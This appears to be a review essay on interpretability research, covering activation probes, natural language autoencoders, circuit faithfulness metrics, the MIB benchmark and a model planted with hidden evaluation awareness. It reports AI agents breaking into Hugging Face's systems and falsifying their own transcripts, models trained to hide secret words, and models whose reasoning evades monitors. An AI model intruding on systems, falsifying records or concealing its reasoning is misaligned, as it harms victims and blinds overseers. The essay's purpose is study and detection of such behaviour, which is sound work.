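On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, the chosen facts were which of 64 words a text contained. New probes detected these facts with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP (chance is 0.5). A new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, though the control almost never did.

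The probes are the more useful result because they can check what the verbaliser writes. Dingeto simulated an adversary that inserted lies into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty that the lies would otherwise have incurred. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. However, someone must choose the facts in advance and train the target model for them. RECAP therefore lacks a main attraction of NLAs, the ability to reveal an unexpected motive in a finished model. It is also not yet known whether RECAP works for facts about a model's plans, which are much harder to label than the words in a text.

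### More layers and harder audits

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests closer to an auditor's work and used them to improve NLAs for Qwen3-8B. In one test, Qwen had to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore seem to contain information that Qwen doesn't use when asked directly, although the verbaliser may have made some of the inferences itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone.

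An ordinary NLA reads one layer, but the information an auditor wants may be in another. On six models trained to hide a secret word, an NLA trained on layer 24 identified the word more reliably when it read an early layer instead. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This version identified the secret words more often and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of earlier positions in the text improved guesses about a book's period but made little difference on other tests.

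To reduce false claims, the researchers trained the NLA for 50 more steps after the usual 500 and used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward accurate statements and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they had injected into Qwen's activations. Using this reward throughout training had made the descriptions vague, so that an announcement from a Korean language programme was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Claude could check only claims about the text and its likely continuations, so the extra training didn't directly test claims about Qwen's reasoning.

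They also averaged activations over up to 256 tokens so that one description could cover a longer passage. Averaging over more tokens made it easier to detect when Qwen was inventing a fact, because the evidence ran through the whole invented passage, but this stopped helping once the window extended beyond that passage. Secret words showed up mainly at the start of Qwen's reply, so averaging diluted them.

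Another variant, which received the activations at 12 consecutive positions, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text into its descriptions, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Its FVE was about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached 0.64, so most of a high FVE can come from copying.

Neither these changes nor longer training made the NLA better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. All the test scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. By step 500, the descriptions were worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written, although reconstruction had kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the short descriptions had lost information useful to an auditor as they made room for information that helped more with reconstructing the activation.

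## Tests where the right answer is known

Bazzani and Mossing had no correct account of Qwen's reasoning to compare with their NLAs' descriptions. Other researchers avoid this problem by testing explanation methods on networks into which someone has built a known computation. They check how much of that computation a method recovers without access to the answer.

### Compiled and planted circuits

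Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, which follows the program exactly without any training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses a Tracr transformer that outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are x's. For "xaxx" it outputs 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The transformer has two layers, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP, which marks the x's, and the second layer's attention head, which averages the marks. A good method should find exactly the connections that link these two parts to each other and to the input and output.

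Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a network with overlapping features. The small transformers in InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) are closer to ordinary networks because they learn their weights by gradient descent. Their training includes interchange interventions, so that swapping a value inside the chosen circuit changes the answer as the chosen algorithm predicts, and swapping anything outside it has no effect. But a person still designed the circuit, and a network trained only on its task may not organise its work so neatly.

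### What replaces the rest of the network

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with less informative ones, and measure how much of the network's behaviour survives. They may replace an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on one other input. The most studied case is GPT-2 completing sentences about Mary and John. If the preference is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, then

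faithfulness = (preference after ablation) / (preference of the full model).

Despite its name, this score measures fidelity.

Suppose the preference is g × (s + t), and the circuit contains only the part that computes s. The signal g means "a name comes next" and is 1 in every test sentence. The signal t is a weaker clue about the names and is 1 in half the sentences and −1 in the rest. In the sentence under test, s = 3 and t = 1, and the other input has t = −1.

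| Replacement for g and t | g | t | Preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average over the sentences | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Values from the other input | 1 | −1 | 2 | 50% |

The circuit is the same every time, but zero ablation stops it from working by removing g, which has nothing to do with which name is right. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if they take that behavior for granted.

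Earlier researchers found a circuit by hand in GPT-2 and reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable ways of measuring it and got scores below 0% and above 100%. In the version that best matched the original hypothesis, they ablated connections instead of whole components, at the token positions the original researchers had specified, and the median score was well over 100%.

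The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. If the full model's preferences on two sentences are 10 and 1, and the circuit's are 8 and 2, averaging the preferences first gives 5/5.5, or 91%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. The original work averaged the preferences first, which also hid how much the scores varied between sentences, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

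Even when the program is known, whether a connection appears to matter can depend on what replaces its values. In the transformer that counts x's, the connection from the input to the second layer's head carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every text, so swapping in values from another text changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros destroys the information. An earlier study counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, then tested three search methods that used or approximated swaps, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the answer key and made all three methods work on connections instead of whole components. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

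### A common benchmark

Methods are therefore comparable only if everyone uses the same ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes this choice and several others. The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Every example comes with a fixed second input for swaps, and researchers can't see the final test set. A fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained in the style of InterpBench, contains a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

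One track of the benchmark concerns circuits. A method ranks the connections in a model, and MIB keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, measuring faithfulness f at each size. If k is the share of connections kept, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds the parts that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size show the same preference as the full model, so a good score also requires finding the parts that hurt performance. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but its CMD is 0.5.

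Ranking connections by swapping them one at a time takes a separate run for each connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. Suppose the output is ReLU(x − 1), x is 0 on the original input, and the swap would change x to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, averages the slope at several points between the two values. At 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

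A version of this refinement that varies the model's input did best on average. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across models and tasks, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Methods that ranked whole components did badly, because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections.

The methods ranked differently on the model with the known circuit. The score there is the chance that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The overall winner scored 0.71, and a close relative that varies the activations instead of the input scored 0.81. Swapping connections one at a time scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, although the same method had an excellent CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2's version of the task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because they gave it too few examples, as it is so slow, and because testing connections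 individually misses their combined effects. One planted circuit is limited evidence for ranking methods, but the result suggests that a method can find circuits that behave like the model and still do poorly when compared with the true circuit.

### Features against neurons

The second track tests methods for finding a variable inside an activation. Researchers propose an algorithm, and each method's score is its interchange intervention accuracy. DAS learns directions for the variable. The other methods start from ready-made units, such as neurons or the features of a public sparse autoencoder, and learn which to swap. The table gives accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. The figures for cities come from additional questions about facts such as a city's continent.

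| Units swapped | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 in addition | City's continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% | 54% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 47% | 68% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% | 38% | 64% |
| The whole activation | 46% | 35% | 53% |

Here "neuron" means any single number in the activation. SAE features are meant to be better units than neurons, but on Llama they were worse. The proposed algorithm helped select which units to swap for both, so a lack of supervision at that stage doesn't explain the difference. DAS had the further advantage of building its directions for the variable being tested. But MIB only tests variables that researchers have already thought of, so it doesn't measure whether an SAE might help someone find a new one.

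The scores for the carried 1 may also be low because the model doesn't use the assumed algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later found signs that Llama doesn't add by carrying, in which case no method should score well. MIB standardises the test, but it provides a known right answer only for the model with the planted circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the standings after an open competition in November 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track. Averaging the rankings from four methods gave the best CPR, reaching 2.43 on GPT-2's Mary-and-John task compared with 1.85 for the earlier overall winner. A CPR that high means the circuits preferred the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 does, so they are good at the task but poor copies of the model. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples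 of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, such as 0.01 on Qwen, but also a poor 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where the best was 0.09.

One team entered the track for variables, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear steps during training. These versions raised the accuracy for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 84% and 83%. The simpler one scored 53% on the carried 1, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues had shown. Testing on a planted variable would be a good way to check for this. None of the new entries in the circuit track has a published score on the model with the known circuit either.

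### A planted suspicion

A circuit for choosing between two names is very different from what safety researchers want to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* comes closer by planting a sign of whether a model thinks it is being tested. Most planted secrets are the same in every conversation, including the hidden motive that agents found more often with an NLA than without one. A model's suspicion that it is being tested varies from prompt to prompt, so the researchers needed a label for each prompt.

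Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to do this but also discussed the habit at length in its reasoning. A second round of training on edited examples removed most of this discussion and kept the symbol in the final answer.

The symbol mostly behaved as intended. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, but in 15% of answers to messages from ordinary users. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model in the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate from 5% to 94%. Telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every set tested.

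The researchers then took activations from before the symbol appeared and tried to predict whether it would. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens. The lens approximates the remaining layers by their average linear effect, which turns an activation into scores for words such as "evaluation". They built all of these on the original Qwen, so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The table shows the best readout of each kind at its best position, which was just before the model began to reason. Chance is 0.5.

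| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from ordinary users | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The last two sets of prompts were made to study test awareness, and on one of them all three tools scored close to chance. The good scores on BBH may mean little, because the problems start with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.973. Much of the oracle's score may not come from its training, because the same model without that training reached 0.580 when the researchers again picked the best of 18 ways to ask the question.

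It is less clear that the tools failed to detect suspicion. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen had described as test questions, but not on those where it had commented on the user's intentions. If a probe correctly detected the second kind of suspicion, it would be marked wrong here. The symbol also stayed rare on tasks with tools, even when the system prompt announced a test. The extra training may have changed how the model represents tests, which would make tools built on the original less accurate. In other respects the task was easy, since the cues were obvious and the model was about to signal its state in writing. The study didn't include an NLA, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used to look for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6.

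### What two laboratories decided

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on practical tasks. One task was to recognise harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. A plain linear probe on the activations did better than probes on SAE features, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

That December the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular safety problems directly, with measurable progress on test tasks. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on this choice. The team judged that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry,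 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). These behaviours involve large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length, while most tests in MIB have a single word or number as the answer.

Henry applies the remark to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and the investigators found successful small falsifications in about 7% of the ones they evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved.

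Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult. Progress has been easier on tools that turn internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence, which fits the evidence on confabulation.

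The change also reflects a greater need for such tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this trend continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more. Anthropic also has actual misbehaviour to investigate, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and wants to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

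Both decisions are about which work will be useful soonest. A linear probe can detect harmful intent better without explaining how a model decides to refuse, and a team that urgently needs a detector may reasonably build the probe first.

### The case for explaining everything

Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are already readable units. If so, SAEs have trouble because they replace parts that didn't need replacing.

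The essay revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed to make sense. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B that looked at each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many functions that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

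Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity a researcher includes. Comparing them with the same count for an untrained Qwen would make them more informative, since labels for features of random networks have scored surprisingly well. A label for when a neuron is active also may not describe its effect, as the two "green" features in Claude showed. Supporters do have some evidence on effects. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion post from Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research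 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

The best argument for a full explanation is that it could cover situations nobody has tested. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 to anticipate safety problems in models that didn't yet exist. A monitor can report a state only once it occurs, but someone who could read a network like a program might find a dangerous branch before any input triggers it.

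Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why readable units wouldn't be enough for that. Two of the overlapping directions from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), have a dot product of −0.5, so a feature that writes along the first appears to suppress any feature that reads along the second, even if the two are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. A person reading the weights would see many such connections and have to work out which ones matter. If researchers could accurately identify the irrelevant and harmful ones, they might be able to delete them and read what remains. Turner and colleagues have begun with a one-layer transformer, scoring each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.
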